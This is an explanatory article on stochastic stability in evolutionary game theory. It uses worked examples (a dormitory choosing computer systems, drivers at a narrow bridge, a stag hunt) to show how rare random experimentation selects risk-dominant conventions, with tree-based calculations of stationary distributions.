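# Stochastic stability: how rare experimentation shapes the long-run outcome of evolutionary games

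## Where a population ends up when people occasionally experiment

Stochastic stability is a concept from evolutionary game theory, which studies large populations of people or animals that follow simple rules instead of reasoning about what perfectly rational opponents would do. It applies when most people usually copy whatever is doing well or choose the best response to current behaviour, but a few occasionally act at random. Because the random choices never stop, no pattern of behaviour lasts forever. But some patterns are easier to reach and harder to leave, and as random choices become rarer, the population spends almost all of its time in these patterns, which are called stochastically stable. Wallace and Young's survey *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) applies the idea to bargaining, public goods, networks and other settings, mostly to find out which of several equilibria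 a population is likely to end up in.

### Ten students and two computer systems

The standard small example comes from *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993). Ten students live in a dormitory, and each uses one of two computer systems. They meet in random pairs and can help each other only if their systems match. When two students meet, each gets a payoff of 2 if both use the better system, A, 1 if both use the worse system, B, and 0 if their systems differ. This is a game in the technical sense because each student picks a strategy (here a computer system) and the payoff depends on both students' choices.

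A best reply is the strategy that pays most against what the population is doing now. If a share s of the dormitory uses A, a student on A can expect 2s from a meeting and a student on B can expect 1 − s, so A is the best reply whenever s is above one third. Four A users out of ten are enough, and three are too few. (To keep the arithmetic clean, students go by the share in the whole dormitory, their own machine included.)

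A student's payoff falls from 2 to 0 if they switch alone when everyone uses A, and from 1 to 0 if they switch alone when everyone uses B. Both situations are strict equilibria, meaning that each person's choice is the only best reply to everyone else's. When everyone in a population plays the same strict equilibrium, the population has a convention. The B convention is worse for all ten students, but none of them has a reason to switch alone.

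Nobody in the dormitory needs to know much for this to work. Equilibrium here is only a resting point of a population that reacts to what it sees, whereas in traditional game theory it rests on players who are rational, know the game, and know that the others are rational too. John Nash, after whom the basic equilibrium concept is named, had already sketched this interpretation in his doctoral thesis. *Population Games* (Blume, 1995) quotes a passage in which he allowed that players might not understand the whole game and might instead gather evidence about which strategies do better.

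Suppose that at the start of each term every student looks at last term's head count and chooses the best reply to it. The state is the number of A users, from 0 to 10, and it evolves as a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. From states 0 to 3, everyone chooses B and the next state is 0. From states 4 to 10, everyone chooses A and the next state is 10.

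States 0 and 10 are absorbing, meaning the process never leaves either one after reaching it. States 0 to 3 form the basin of attraction of the B convention, and states 4 to 10 form that of the A convention. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves once inside, and that contains no smaller set with the same property. An absorbing state is a recurrent class with one member, and the dormitory's only recurrent classes are its two absorbing states.

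Without experiments, the outcome depends entirely on history. A dormitory that starts with three A users settles on B for good, and one that starts with four settles on A. The model gives no reason to expect one convention more than the other.

### Four experiments against seven

Suppose that each term, each student has a small probability ε of skipping the calculation and picking a system by tossing a coin. The cause could be curiosity, a mistake, or a newcomer who brings a machine from home. Researchers call these random choices mutations, errors or trembles, but the arithmetic is the same. Half of the coin tosses land on the system the student would have chosen anyway, so a given student ends up on the other system with probability ε/2.

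If everyone uses B and one, two or three students turn up with A, B is still the best reply, and the dormitory returns to B the next term. If four students turn up with A in the same term, A becomes the best reply for everybody and the whole dormitory switches to A. Moving the dormitory from A to B is harder, because A remains the best reply as long as four students still use it. Seven students must therefore turn up with B at once.

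For small ε the chances per term are roughly

- from B to A: p ≈ 210 × (ε/2)⁴
- from A to B: q ≈ 120 × (ε/2)⁷

where 210 is the number of ways to pick four students out of ten and 120 the number of ways to pick seven. Larger groups of simultaneous experimenters can also tip the dormitory, but their probability shrinks faster and drops out of the comparison.

With this timing, what students do next term depends only on whether the head count is below four or not. That allows a shortcut: treat the dormitory as a chain with just two states, "B's side" and "A's side". Let x be the share of terms that it spends on A's side over an unlimited run. Crossings from A to B must be as frequent as crossings from B to A, because the dormitory cannot cross one way twice without crossing back in between. This gives

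x × q = (1 − x) × p, and so x = p / (p + q) ≈ 1 / (1 + ε³/14).

The share of time on B's side is therefore about ε³/14. The exact figures, which include the larger groups of experimenters, are these:

| ε | Chance per term of leaving B's side | Chance per term of leaving A's side | Share of time on B's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 4.5 | 1 in 285 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 78 | 1 in 110,000 | 0.07% |
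| 0.1 | 1 in 970 | 1 in 12 million | 0.008% |
| 0.02 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 860 billion | 0.00006% |

Both conventions become more durable as experiments become rarer, but A's durability grows much faster, because upsetting A takes three more simultaneous experiments and each one multiplies the probability by ε. The constants 210 and 120 matter less and less. Because upsetting A takes seven experiments and upsetting B takes four, no fixed constants could change which convention wins in the limit, so the method comes down to counting experiments. A's higher payoff affects this count only by making A the best reply once one third of the dormitory uses it, instead of one half.

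The stationary distribution of the process is the share of time it spends in each state over an unlimited run. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) calls it the invariant distribution and also interprets it in terms of beliefs. If it describes your beliefs about where the population is, learning only that one more period has passed gives you no reason to change them. In symbols, a stationary distribution is a row of probabilities q that satisfies q = qP, where P is the table of chances of moving from each state to each state.

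When ε is above zero, enough experiments can move the population from any state to any other. A standard theorem on Markov chains then implies that there is exactly one stationary distribution, and that the share of time spent in each state approaches it from any starting point. The dormitory that began with three A users and the one that began with four therefore spend the same share of time in each state in the long run.

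At any fixed ε the distribution gives some weight to all eleven states, but the weights are unequal. With ε at 0.1 the dormitory is almost always on A's side, but all ten students use A in only about 60% of terms, because someone is usually experimenting. With ε at 0.02 all ten use A in about 90% of terms. As ε goes to zero, the stationary distribution approaches the limit distribution, which in the dormitory puts all its weight on state 10. States with positive weight in the limit distribution are stochastically stable. Kandori and his co-authors call such a state a "long run equilibrium".

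Bergin and Lipman point out that when ε is exactly zero, a process with more than one recurrent class has infinitely many stationary distributions. In the dormitory, any weighting of state 0 and state 10 is stationary. Blume shows that the limit distribution as ε shrinks towards zero is always one of these, so in the limit, rare experiments select among the existing stationary distributions.

### Two meanings of "no absorbing state"

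The statement that a model "has no absorbing state" can describe two largely unrelated situations, so it is easy to misinterpret.

With experiments, no state of any game is absorbing. For example, seven simultaneous coin tosses can end the A convention. This is true whenever ε is positive, so it doesn't distinguish one game from another. Conventions in such a model are quasi-stable, meaning the population stays in one for a long time but eventually leaves. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) describes a society that occasionally switches from one convention to another, with only some conventions keeping positive probability as mistakes become rare.

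In some games, the population never settles into a single state, even when nobody experiments. In Blume's version of the model, where people revise their choices one at a time, a state is absorbing if and only if it is a strict equilibrium, so a game without a strict equilibrium has no absorbing state.

One of Blume's examples, retold as a story about fashion, illustrates this. There are two groups, trendsetters and followers, and each person wears red, blue or grey. When a trendsetter meets a follower and neither wears grey, both get 2 if their colours differ, while the trendsetter gets 1 and the follower gets 3 if they match. If both wear grey, each gets 1. If only one does, both get 0.

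The state in which everyone wears grey is a strict equilibrium, and hence an absorbing state. But if nobody wears grey, nobody ever has a reason to start. Followers keep switching to the trendsetters' colour, and trendsetters keep switching away from it. The states in which nobody wears grey therefore form one recurrent class, in which each state eventually leads to all the others and none leads out. If grey is not an option, only this chase remains, and the game has no absorbing state with or without experiments.

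Stochastic stability still gives an answer here, because it is a property of recurrent classes. Blume notes that if one state in a class is stochastically stable, every state in it is. Bergin and Lipman add that the relative weights of the states in a class are the same in every stationary distribution of the process without experiments that gives the class any weight. So even where nothing settles, each combination of colours has a definite long-run share of time, though one cannot predict that people will wear red.

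### Where the idea came from

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, sought to explain why male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and why mule deer do not attack an opponent that has turned away. They explained this restraint with the evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly a strategy that no mutant can beat once most of the population uses it. That test considers a rare mutant in an otherwise uniform population. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, objected that it does not capture long-run stability under continuing random shocks, because a population that recovers from any single small shock may still give way when several come close together. They defined stability for a system under such shocks and showed that it differs both from Maynard Smith's concept and from the attractors of ordinary dynamical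 systems, the states to which a system returns after a small push. As Cabrales recounts, their shocks act on the replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. The January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* then carried papers by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and by Young, one directly after the other. Both moved the randomness from the population as a whole into the choices of individuals, which makes it possible to count experiments.

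### The order of work

The method used for the dormitory also finds the stochastically stable states of any other game. The analyst first specifies who is in the population, what they see, when they revise their choices and what counts as an experiment. The analyst then sets ε to zero and finds every recurrent class, including cycles. The next step is to find the resistance between each pair of classes in each direction, which is the smallest number of experiments that takes the population from one class to the other. With two classes, the analyst only has to compare two numbers, such as seven and four. With three or more, the analyst also has to keep track of indirect routes, because the easiest way out of one convention may lead through another.

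This answer depends on the assumptions behind it, above all that everyone experiments at the same rate in every state. Bergin and Lipman proved that if the rate can vary freely between states, suitable small rates can bring the long-run outcome as close as one likes to any stationary distribution of the process without experiments. In the dormitory, one such distribution has everybody using B forever. The predicted outcome can also take a long time to arrive. With ε at 0.02, a dormitory that starts on B will stay there for about 500,000 terms on average before A takes over.

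## Setting up the model and finding where it settles without experiments

The dormitory is a special case of a model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob in which N players repeatedly play a game with two strategies. The state z is the number of players currently using strategy 1, and each period it moves from z to b(z) as some players reconsider their strategies. The only requirement on b is that z rises when users of strategy 1 earn more on average than users of strategy 2, falls when they earn less, and stays the same when the two groups earn the same. One player might switch per period, or half the population, or everybody, as in the dormitory.

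Students are never matched with themselves, so if z students use system A, each of them has z − 1 possible partners who also use it. In a dormitory of ten, A users then earn 2(z − 1)/9 on average and B users earn (9 − z)/9. A users still earn more than B users once there are at least four of them, so the earlier arithmetic, which counted a student's own machine, gave the right threshold.

After players adjust, each one independently switches to the other strategy with probability ε. This ε corresponds to ε/2 in the dormitory example, because half of the students' coin tosses changed nothing.

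Kandori and his co-authors justify the model with three hypotheses: inertia, myopia and experimentation. Inertia means that not everybody reacts at once, because switching takes time and money and people do not watch each other constantly. Myopia means that those who do react choose the strategy with the highest current payoff, without forecasting what others will do later. Inertia makes myopia more reasonable, because if few people change in any period, a strategy that does well today will probably still do well for a while. Experimentation means that there is a small chance of a person choosing at random.

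The hypotheses fit some versions of b better than others. If the whole dormitory can switch in one term, there is no inertia to justify the myopia, and a student who expects the others to do the same calculation should respond to next term's head count instead of last term's. The result still holds in a coordination game, because with ε at zero the two conventions have the same basins of attraction whether one student switches per term or all of them do.

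The only complication is a tie, as in a dormitory of eleven with four A users, where both systems earn 0.6 on average and so b(4) = 4. That state is absorbing although it is not a convention, and a single flip is enough to move the dormitory out of it.

### Young's players reply to a sample of the past

*The Evolution of Conventions* presents the other standard model, Young's adaptive play, which covers games with any finite number of players and strategies. The game has n roles, such as buyer and seller, and a large population contains a separate class of people for each role. Each period, n people, one drawn at random from each class, play the game once, and their choices make up that period's play. Before choosing, each person looks at a random k of the last m plays, treats the frequencies in that sample as a forecast of what the others will do, and chooses a best reply. With probability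 ε, they choose at random instead.

Bokrantz (2010) specifies in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* that everyone in a class has the same payoffs and available strategies, and that some of the last m plays may be more likely than others to be sampled, as long as each has some chance.

The people in Young's model are as myopic as the students, but their inertia comes from memory. One odd play is only one of the m entries in that memory, and people forget it after m periods.

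| | Kandori, Mailath and Rob | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Who plays | The same N players every period | One person from each of n classes, picked afresh every period |
| State | Number of players using strategy 1 | The last m plays, in order |
| What people react to | What each strategy earns now | A random k of the last m plays |
| Adjustment | Any move towards the better-paid strategy | A best reply to the sample |
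| Experiment | A flip to the other strategy, with chance ε | A random choice of strategy, with chance ε |
| A convention | All N players use the same strategy | The same strict equilibrium m times in a row |

### Finding the recurrent classes

When ε is zero, we find where either model settles by working out which states can lead to which. If some path of positive-probability moves leads away from a state and no such path leads back, the state belongs to no recurrent class, even if the process may stay there for a long time. A process with finitely many states always has at least one recurrent class.

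One can do this by eye for the dormitory's eleven states. Adaptive play has far more states. Two players with two strategies each and a memory of six plays have 4⁶ = 4,096 possible histories, and a memory of ten gives over a million. The absorbing states are still easy to find because, as Bokrantz explains, a history is absorbing exactly when the same strict equilibrium fills all m places. Anyone who samples from such a history sees only that equilibrium and has only one best reply to it, so the next play repeats it.

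The hard part is showing that there are no recurrent classes other than the conventions. For this, it is enough to find a path of positive probability from each history to a convention. If the chance of reaching a convention within M periods is at least p > 0 from every history, then the chance of not having reached one after r × M periods is at most (1 − p)ʳ, which goes to zero as r grows.

Whether such paths exist depends on the game. A game's best-reply graph has a point for every combination of strategies, and an arrow wherever one player, moving alone, can switch to a best reply against what the others are doing. A strict equilibrium is a point with no arrows leading out. *Convergence of independent adaptive learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2007) uses this graph to restate Young's condition: a game is weakly acyclic if from every point some path of arrows leads to a strict equilibrium. The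 graph may contain cycles, as long as a path leads from each one to a strict equilibrium.

Each point has a shortest path to a strict equilibrium, and L is the length of the longest of these shortest paths. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, L is 2 because both have to switch from mutual silence, one after the other. In a coordination game with two strategies, L is 1 because when two players are mismatched, only one has to switch.

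Khan (2021) lists coordination games, the prisoner's dilemma and Nash's demand game, in which people claim shares of a pie, among the weakly acyclic games in *Evolution of conventions in games between behavioural rules*. Potential games are also weakly acyclic, at least when there are no ties. Arieli and Young point out in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* that every better reply by any player in a potential game raises one common quantity, so a path of such replies can never return to its start.

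The fashion game of trendsetters and followers is not weakly acyclic, because no path of best replies leads from red and blue to its strict equilibrium in grey. Khan gives a three-by-three game that is also not weakly acyclic and shows that adaptive play may never reach its equilibrium, however small the samples.

This failure depends on people considering only best replies. *Generalizing Better Response Paths and Weakly Acyclic Games* (2024) studies rules under which a player who is already best-replying stays put, while one who is not may try any strategy, even a bad one. Play then converges in a wider class of games, including every two-player game with a strict equilibrium. If a trendsetter and a follower are both in red, the trendsetter is dissatisfied and might try grey. The follower is then dissatisfied too and might also try grey, after which neither wants to change. Unlike the experimentation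 represented by ε, this kind stops once everyone is content.

### Two drivers at a narrow bridge

Only one player changes strategy along each arrow, but in adaptive play everyone chooses again every period. Two players who fail to coordinate can therefore both switch to match each other and fail again. An example from Young, which Khan and Bokrantz both retell, shows how random sampling lets them break out of this cycle.

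Suppose that every day an uphill driver and a downhill driver meet at a bridge with room for one car. Each can go or yield. If both go or both yield, neither gets anything. If exactly one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets √2, about 1.41. The two possible conventions are that uphill drivers yield or that downhill drivers yield. A driver who expects the other to yield with probability y gets √2 × y on average from going and 1 − y from yielding, so going is the best reply when y is above 0.41.

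Suppose memory covers six days, both drivers yielded on all of them, and every driver looks at all six days, so that k = m = 6. Each sees that the other side has always yielded, so both go. Both go for four days in total, until only two of the last six days show yielding. Two in six is below 0.41, so both yield. After three days of yielding, going is the best reply again. The drivers repeat this seven-day cycle forever and never get past each other. Both sides always see the same record, so they always make the same choice, and the square root in the payoffs ensures that no driver is ever indifferent. The seven histories form a recurrent class, even though the game is weakly acyclic.

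Now let each driver look at only two of the six days, with every pair equally likely. A sample with one yield and one go makes y one half, so going is the best reply. A driver therefore yields only after seeing two days on which the other side went. On days 7 and 8 no sample contains two such days, so both drivers go. On day 9 their samples can differ. The uphill driver might look at days 7 and 8 and yield, while the downhill driver looks at any other pair of days and goes. The table shows one way play could continue, with the uphill driver yielding and the downhill driver going every day from then on.

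| Day | Downhill drivers' last six moves | Chance that the uphill driver yields | Chance that the downhill driver goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 yield, 2 go | 1/15 | 14/15 |
| 10 | 3 yield, 3 go | 3/15 | 14/15 |
| 11 | 2 yield, 4 go | 6/15 | 14/15 |
| 12 | 1 yield, 5 go | 10/15 | 14/15 |
| 13 | 6 go | 1 | 14/15 |
| 14 | 6 go | 1 | 1 |

After day 14 all six remembered plays are the same, and the convention that uphill drivers yield is permanent. This exact sequence has a probability of about 1 in 400, but many other routes lead to a convention, including the mirror image in which downhill drivers yield, and the drivers have unlimited time. No driver experimented; each chose a best reply to what they had seen.

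### How incomplete the sampling has to be

By Young's theorem, adaptive play without errors reaches a convention with probability one from any starting history in every weakly acyclic game, provided k is at most m/(L + 2). For the bridge, L is 1, so the condition holds if drivers sample at most a third of the plays they remember. Sampling two days out of six just meets it.

The L + 2 comes from constructing a path to a strict equilibrium. With positive probability, everyone samples the same k plays for k periods in a row and replies in the same way each time, producing a run of k identical plays. If that play is a strict equilibrium, players can keep sampling the latest run until the equilibrium fills the memory. If it is not, the player who moves along the next arrow samples the new run and switches, while the others keep sampling older plays and so repeat their actions. After k periods,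 this produces another run, one step further along the path. Memory has to hold the original k plays, the first run, and one more run for each of up to L steps. With a larger k, a player who should repeat their action might no longer remember the plays that lead them to do so.

Khan shows that a third is enough in every weakly acyclic game with two players, even when L is large. The two players take turns changing strategy along the path, and the one whose strategy stays fixed never has to look back further than two runs. Khan's version also assumes much less about the players, who need not best-reply to a mixed sample. When the sample shows only one strategy for each of the other players, it is enough that a player best-replies with positive probability. If those strategies belong to a strict equilibrium, the player must play either their part in it or something their own side did recently.

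These bounds are all sufficient conditions, and for the simplest games they are much stricter than necessary. Researchers often assume that people sample at most half of the plays they remember. Wicks and Greenwald (2012), for example, do so in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* when they quote a result from Young's 1998 book. In *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024) proved that any incomplete sampling is enough for convergence in coordination games with two players and two strategies, so k can be as high as m − 1. They also found that the sample size does not affect which conventions are most likely in the long run.

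The bridge example shows why missing one day can be enough for drivers to coordinate. Suppose each driver looks at five of the six days, and three of the six show yielding. A driver who misses one of those three counts two yields in five and yields. A driver who misses one of the other three counts three in five and goes. Each happens half the time, so the drivers have an even chance of getting past each other that day. Starting from six days of mutual yielding, the most direct route to the convention that uphill drivers yield has a probability of 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 400 for the route in the table.

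For larger games, Young's and Khan's conditions are still the safe ones to use. Setting k equal to m can produce recurrent classes, like the drivers' seven-day cycle, that exist only because everyone has identical information.

### Choices that change where the population settles

The modeller first chooses between one population and several. If the drivers at the bridge cannot tell who is going uphill, they cannot learn the rule "uphill drivers yield". They form a single population, and no state in which everyone does the same thing is an equilibrium. With ten drivers who each respond to what the other nine do, play settles at six who go and four who yield, and 21 of the 45 possible pairs fail to get past each other. Modelling these drivers as two populations would allow a convention they cannot follow. Putting buyers and sellers into one population would be the opposite mistake, because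 it would rule out conventions that real people could follow.

Having two populations does not guarantee a convention either. The hawk–dove game resembles the bridge, with hawks who insist and doves who give way. Earlier work had found that two populations nearly always end up with hawks on one side and doves on the other. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) showed that if people judge by a few past interactions, both populations can instead settle on a mixture in which hawks often meet hawks. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), by the same researchers, found that behaviour in coordination games converges to one of the coordinated equilibria when everyone has the same sample size, large or small. When some people rely on small samples and others on large ones, failure to coordinate can persist. Young's assumption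 that everyone has the same k can therefore affect whether a convention forms.

Timing matters most in games where people want to do the opposite of others. If the ten indistinguishable drivers from before reconsider one at a time, they end up at six and four and stay there. If all ten reconsider at once, they stay at six and four only if they start there. From any other split, they alternate forever between ten who go and ten who yield. That cycle is a recurrent class of the model as specified, but it would disappear if the drivers did not all act in step, and few real populations act in step. In Sandholm's lecture notes on stochastic evolutionary game dynamics, each person has a random alarm clock and reconsiders when it rings, so two people almost never move at the same instant. For the dormitory, both timings lead to the same two conventions.

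A modeller also has to decide what players can see. Young's players observe what others did and know their own payoffs. Melo and Lopes instead model players who remember only their own moves and rewards, and give a convergence result under the same bound on k. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, all 1,000 runs ended with both prisoners confessing, though this is an easy test because the game has only one equilibrium. Some guarantees for players with this little information are weaker than Young's. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) contrasts Young's result that play converges with probability one with a rule by Marden, Young, Arslan and Shamma that uses only players' own payoffs and keeps play at an equilibrium most of the time.

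Finally, people might copy each other instead of working out best replies. Under the imitative rules in Sandholm's notes, a person who reconsiders looks at someone picked at random and may adopt that person's strategy. Nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses, so without experiments every uniform population is absorbing, including one in which all prisoners stay silent even though each would gain by confessing. Pure imitation also fails Khan's requirement on behavioural rules, but a mixture of imitation and best replies satisfies it. Imitation suits people who cannot evaluate a strategy until they have seen someone use it, but is a poor choice for people who could work out that an unused strategy would do better.

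## Counting experiments in two-strategy games

Even if we know where a population can settle, we still need to work out how it divides its time among those places once people experiment. The two-state shortcut used for the dormitory fails when only some people react in each period, because earlier experiments may already have moved the population part of the way from one state to the other. For the general case, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, as well as Young, use a theorem by the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell that constructs the stationary distribution from trees.

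### Two hunters and nine trees

Rousseau wrote about a deer hunt that needs every man at his post, and about a hunter who leaves his to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigns payoffs to this story. Hunting stag pays 4 if the other person also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 3. The game has two strict equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare.

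Suppose there are only two hunters, and the state is the number who hunt stag (0, 1 or 2). If they hunt different animals, the one hunting hare earns 3 and the other earns nothing, so both plan to hunt hare the next day. If they hunt the same animal, they plan to continue. Each then departs from the plan with probability ε. From states 0 and 1, the next state is 0 with probability (1 − ε)², 1 with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and 2 with probability ε². From state 2, the next state is 2 with probability (1 − ε)², 1 with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and 0 with probability ε².

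A rooted tree has one state as its root and one arrow out of every other state, and following the arrows always leads to the root. With three states, each root has three trees. A tree's weight is the product of the probabilities of the moves along its arrows.

| Root | Trees, with approximate weights for small ε | Sum at ε = 0.01 | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (both hunt hare) | 2→1→0: 2ε; 1→0 and 2→0: ε²; 1→2→0: ε⁴ | 0.0195 | 97.5% |
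| 1 (one of each) | 0→1 and 2→1: 4ε²; 0→2→1: 2ε³; 2→0→1: 2ε³ | 0.0004 | 2% |
| 2 (both hunt stag) | 1→0→2: ε²; 0→1→2: 2ε³; 0→2 and 1→2: ε⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.5% |

The last column is each sum divided by the total of all three, 0.02. These shares are the stationary distribution. The theorem is that in every Markov chain with finitely many states, where each state can eventually lead to every other, the tree sums are proportional to the shares of time spent in each state.

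Pitman and Tang (2016), in *Tree formulas, mean first passage times and Kemeny's constant*, trace the result, now called the Markov chain tree theorem, to a lemma that Freidlin and Wentzell needed for their work on systems under small random disturbances. Others formulated it in graph theory and in the study of biological systems, and Leighton and Rivest gave it its present name.

### Why the tree sums work

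Let Σⱼ be the sum of the weights of all trees rooted at state j, and let pᵢⱼ be the chance of moving from i to j. These sums are proportional to the stationary distribution if, for every j, adding Σᵢ × pᵢⱼ over all states i gives Σⱼ. This is the condition q = qP written out for each state.

Pitman and Tang give a three-sentence proof, expanded here. Adding an arrow from i to j to a tree rooted at i gives every state exactly one outgoing arrow. The tree already contains a path from j to i, so the new arrow closes a loop through j, and there is no other loop. If i and j are the same state, the loop is an arrow from j to itself. Doing this for every i and every tree rooted at i produces a collection of one-loop graphs whose weights add up to the left-hand side.

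For the right-hand side, we multiply Σⱼ by the sum of pⱼₖ over all states k. That sum is 1 because the population must be in some state next period, so Σⱼ does not change. Each term of the product corresponds to a tree rooted at j with an arrow added from j to some k, which also closes a single loop through j.

Both procedures produce every graph with a single loop through j exactly once. For the two hunters, one such graph is the loop 0→2→1→0. Removing the arrow into 0 gives 0→2→1, a tree rooted at 1, and removing the arrow out of 0 gives 2→1→0, a tree rooted at 0. The two sides are equal because they are sums over the same graphs with the same weights. The chain has only one stationary distribution, so the tree sums are proportional to it.

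### Only the cheapest tree matters

Adding up every tree soon becomes impractical, because n states give nⁿ⁻² trees for each root, or more than two billion for the dormitory's eleven states. But when ε is small, almost all of them are negligible.

If the population is in state i, adjustment takes it to b(i) without experiments. For it to reach state j instead, at least |b(i) − j| people must experiment. Call this number the resistance of the step from i to j. The probability of the step is roughly a constant times ε raised to its resistance, so the weight of a tree is roughly a constant times ε raised to the total resistance of its arrows.

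As in the dormitory, higher powers of ε become negligible as ε goes to zero, whatever their constants. Each state's sum therefore behaves like the weight of its tree with the lowest power of ε, or the combined weight of those trees if several tie. The stochastically stable states are the ones for which this lowest power is smallest. For the two hunters, it is 1 for state 0 and 2 for each of the other states, so only state 0 is stochastically stable.

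### Why one large jump is cheaper than a gradual climb

In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, a population leaves a convention more easily when many people experiment at once than when it drifts out one experiment at a time. They illustrate the reason with a population of six. Suppose strategy 2 earns more when at most three people use strategy 1, and strategy 1 earns more when four or more do. Everyone currently uses strategy 2, so to leave this convention the population has to get from state 0 to state 4, where the state is the number of people using strategy 1.

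| Route | Cost if one person adjusts per period | Cost if everyone adjusts at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0→4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0→2→4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 0→1→2→3→4 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 |

Stopping on the way takes more experiments because adjustment undoes earlier ones. If one person has switched to strategy 1, that person switches back in the next period, and reaching state 2 then takes two new experiments instead of one. Because b(i) is below i at every state between 0 and the threshold, each stop adds at least one experiment. The direct jump has no stops, so it takes 4 experiments whether people adjust quickly or slowly.

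The tree rooted at state 6 with the fewest experiments consists of this jump and the moves that adjustment makes in every other state without experiments. It needs 4 experiments. The minimal tree rooted at state 0 has the jump from 6 to 3 instead, and needs 3. A tree with any other root needs experiments to leave both state 0 and state 6, at least 4 in total. State 0 is therefore the only stochastically stable state.

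If people reconsider one at a time, as in Sandholm's lecture notes, leaving the convention still takes four experiments, because four people in a row can experiment before anyone else reacts. Sandholm compares leaving a convention to swimming upstream against a current of constant strength, where the difficulty depends only on the distance.

### The larger basin wins

The same argument works for any number of players N and any game with two strict equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. Let D₁ be what a person loses by being the only one to abandon convention 1, and D₂ the corresponding loss for convention 2. Against a large population, strategy 1 is the best reply once its share of users exceeds D₂/(D₁ + D₂). In a finite population, nobody meets themselves, and the number of users at which the two strategies earn the same is

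z* = N × D₂/(D₁ + D₂) + (difference in pay between convention 1 and convention 2)/(D₁ + D₂).

States below z* lead to convention 2 and states above it lead to convention 1. Leaving convention 2 takes the smallest whole number of experiments above z*, which equals the number of states in its basin of attraction because the states are numbered from zero. Leaving convention 1 likewise takes as many experiments as there are states in its basin. The tree rooted at each convention contains the jump out of the other, so the convention with the larger basin has the tree with fewer experiments and is stochastically stable.

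The second term in the formula does not grow with N, so in a large population the basins depend only on D₁ and D₂, and convention 1 is selected if D₁ is larger. This condition means that strategy 1 is the best reply when half the population uses each strategy, which is the definition of a risk dominant convention. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had introduced risk dominance as a criterion for rational players who are unsure what others will do, though they gave priority to the equilibrium that gives everyone a higher payoff. Harsanyi later dropped that priority. Kandori and his co-authors arrived at risk dominance with players who do not reason about each other.

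A higher payoff helps a convention only by increasing what a person loses by abandoning it alone. If a mismatch gives both people the same payoff, whichever strategy each of them uses, as in the dormitory, the convention with the higher payoff always has the larger D and is selected in a large population. If one strategy is dominant, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other person does, a large population can settle only on that strategy, so there are no alternatives for experiments to select between.

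### Twenty hunters

In the stag hunt, someone who abandons the stag convention alone loses 1, as their payoff falls from 4 to 3, while someone who abandons the hare convention alone loses 3, as their payoff falls from 3 to 0. Hare is therefore risk dominant, although everyone would be better off hunting stag.

With 20 hunters, z* is 20 × 3/4 + 1/4 = 15.25. If 15 hunt stag, each has 14 fellow stag hunters among 19 possible partners and earns 2.95 on average, just short of the 3 from hunting hare. If 16 do, each earns 3.16. It therefore takes 16 simultaneous experiments to upset the hare convention and 5 to upset the stag convention.

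If everyone adjusts at once, the dormitory calculation applies here too. The chance per day of leaving the hare convention is about 4,845 × ε¹⁶, and the chance of leaving the stag convention is about 15,504 × ε⁵. The share of time spent in the stag convention is therefore about 0.31 × ε¹¹.

| Hunters | Experiments that upset all-hare | Experiments that upset all-stag | Share of time in all-stag |
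|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 × ε |
| 20 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 × ε¹¹ |
| 100 | 76 | 25 | 0.33 × ε⁵¹ |

If each of the twenty hunters departs from the plan one day in ten, a population that hunts stag abandons it after about 23 days on average, while a population that hunts hare continues for about three trillion. Adding hunters makes the long-run outcome favor hare more strongly, because the number of simultaneous departures needed to abandon hare exceeds the number needed to abandon stag by about half the population.

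Sandholm's lecture notes contain a similar calculation for 100 people who reconsider one at a time. Hare pays 2, a successful stag hunt pays 3, and a person who reconsiders chooses at random one time in ten. Nearly all the time, between 88 and 100 people hunt hare. In a variant, hare still pays 2, but stag pays 7 times the square of the share of people who hunt it, or 7 when everyone does. The population again spends nearly all its time with at least 88 people hunting hare, because stag is the best reply only once about 53% of people hunt it, which is still more than half. Under this kind of experimentation, only the number of experiments needed to leave each convention matters, and leaving the stag convention takes slightly fewer than leaving the hare convention, even though stag pays three and a half times as much when everyone hunts it.

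Young's model selects the same convention, but the count is slightly different. Suppose each hunter looks at ten remembered hunts. Hunting stag is the best reply if the other side hunted stag in at least eight of them, so it takes eight experiments to upset the hare convention and three to upset the stag convention. These experiments don't have to happen on the same day, because the hunters still remember earlier ones.

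Skyrms treats the stag hunt as a model of the social contract. Hunting hare is the state of nature, and hunting stag is a cooperative arrangement that benefits everyone, but only if others join. Without chance events, a population of hare hunters can never switch to stag. Skyrms observes that when chance events are included, the model mostly explains how a social contract might fall apart by itself. He does not accept this as the whole story, since social contracts also form, and people in experiments will hunt stag even when it is risky.

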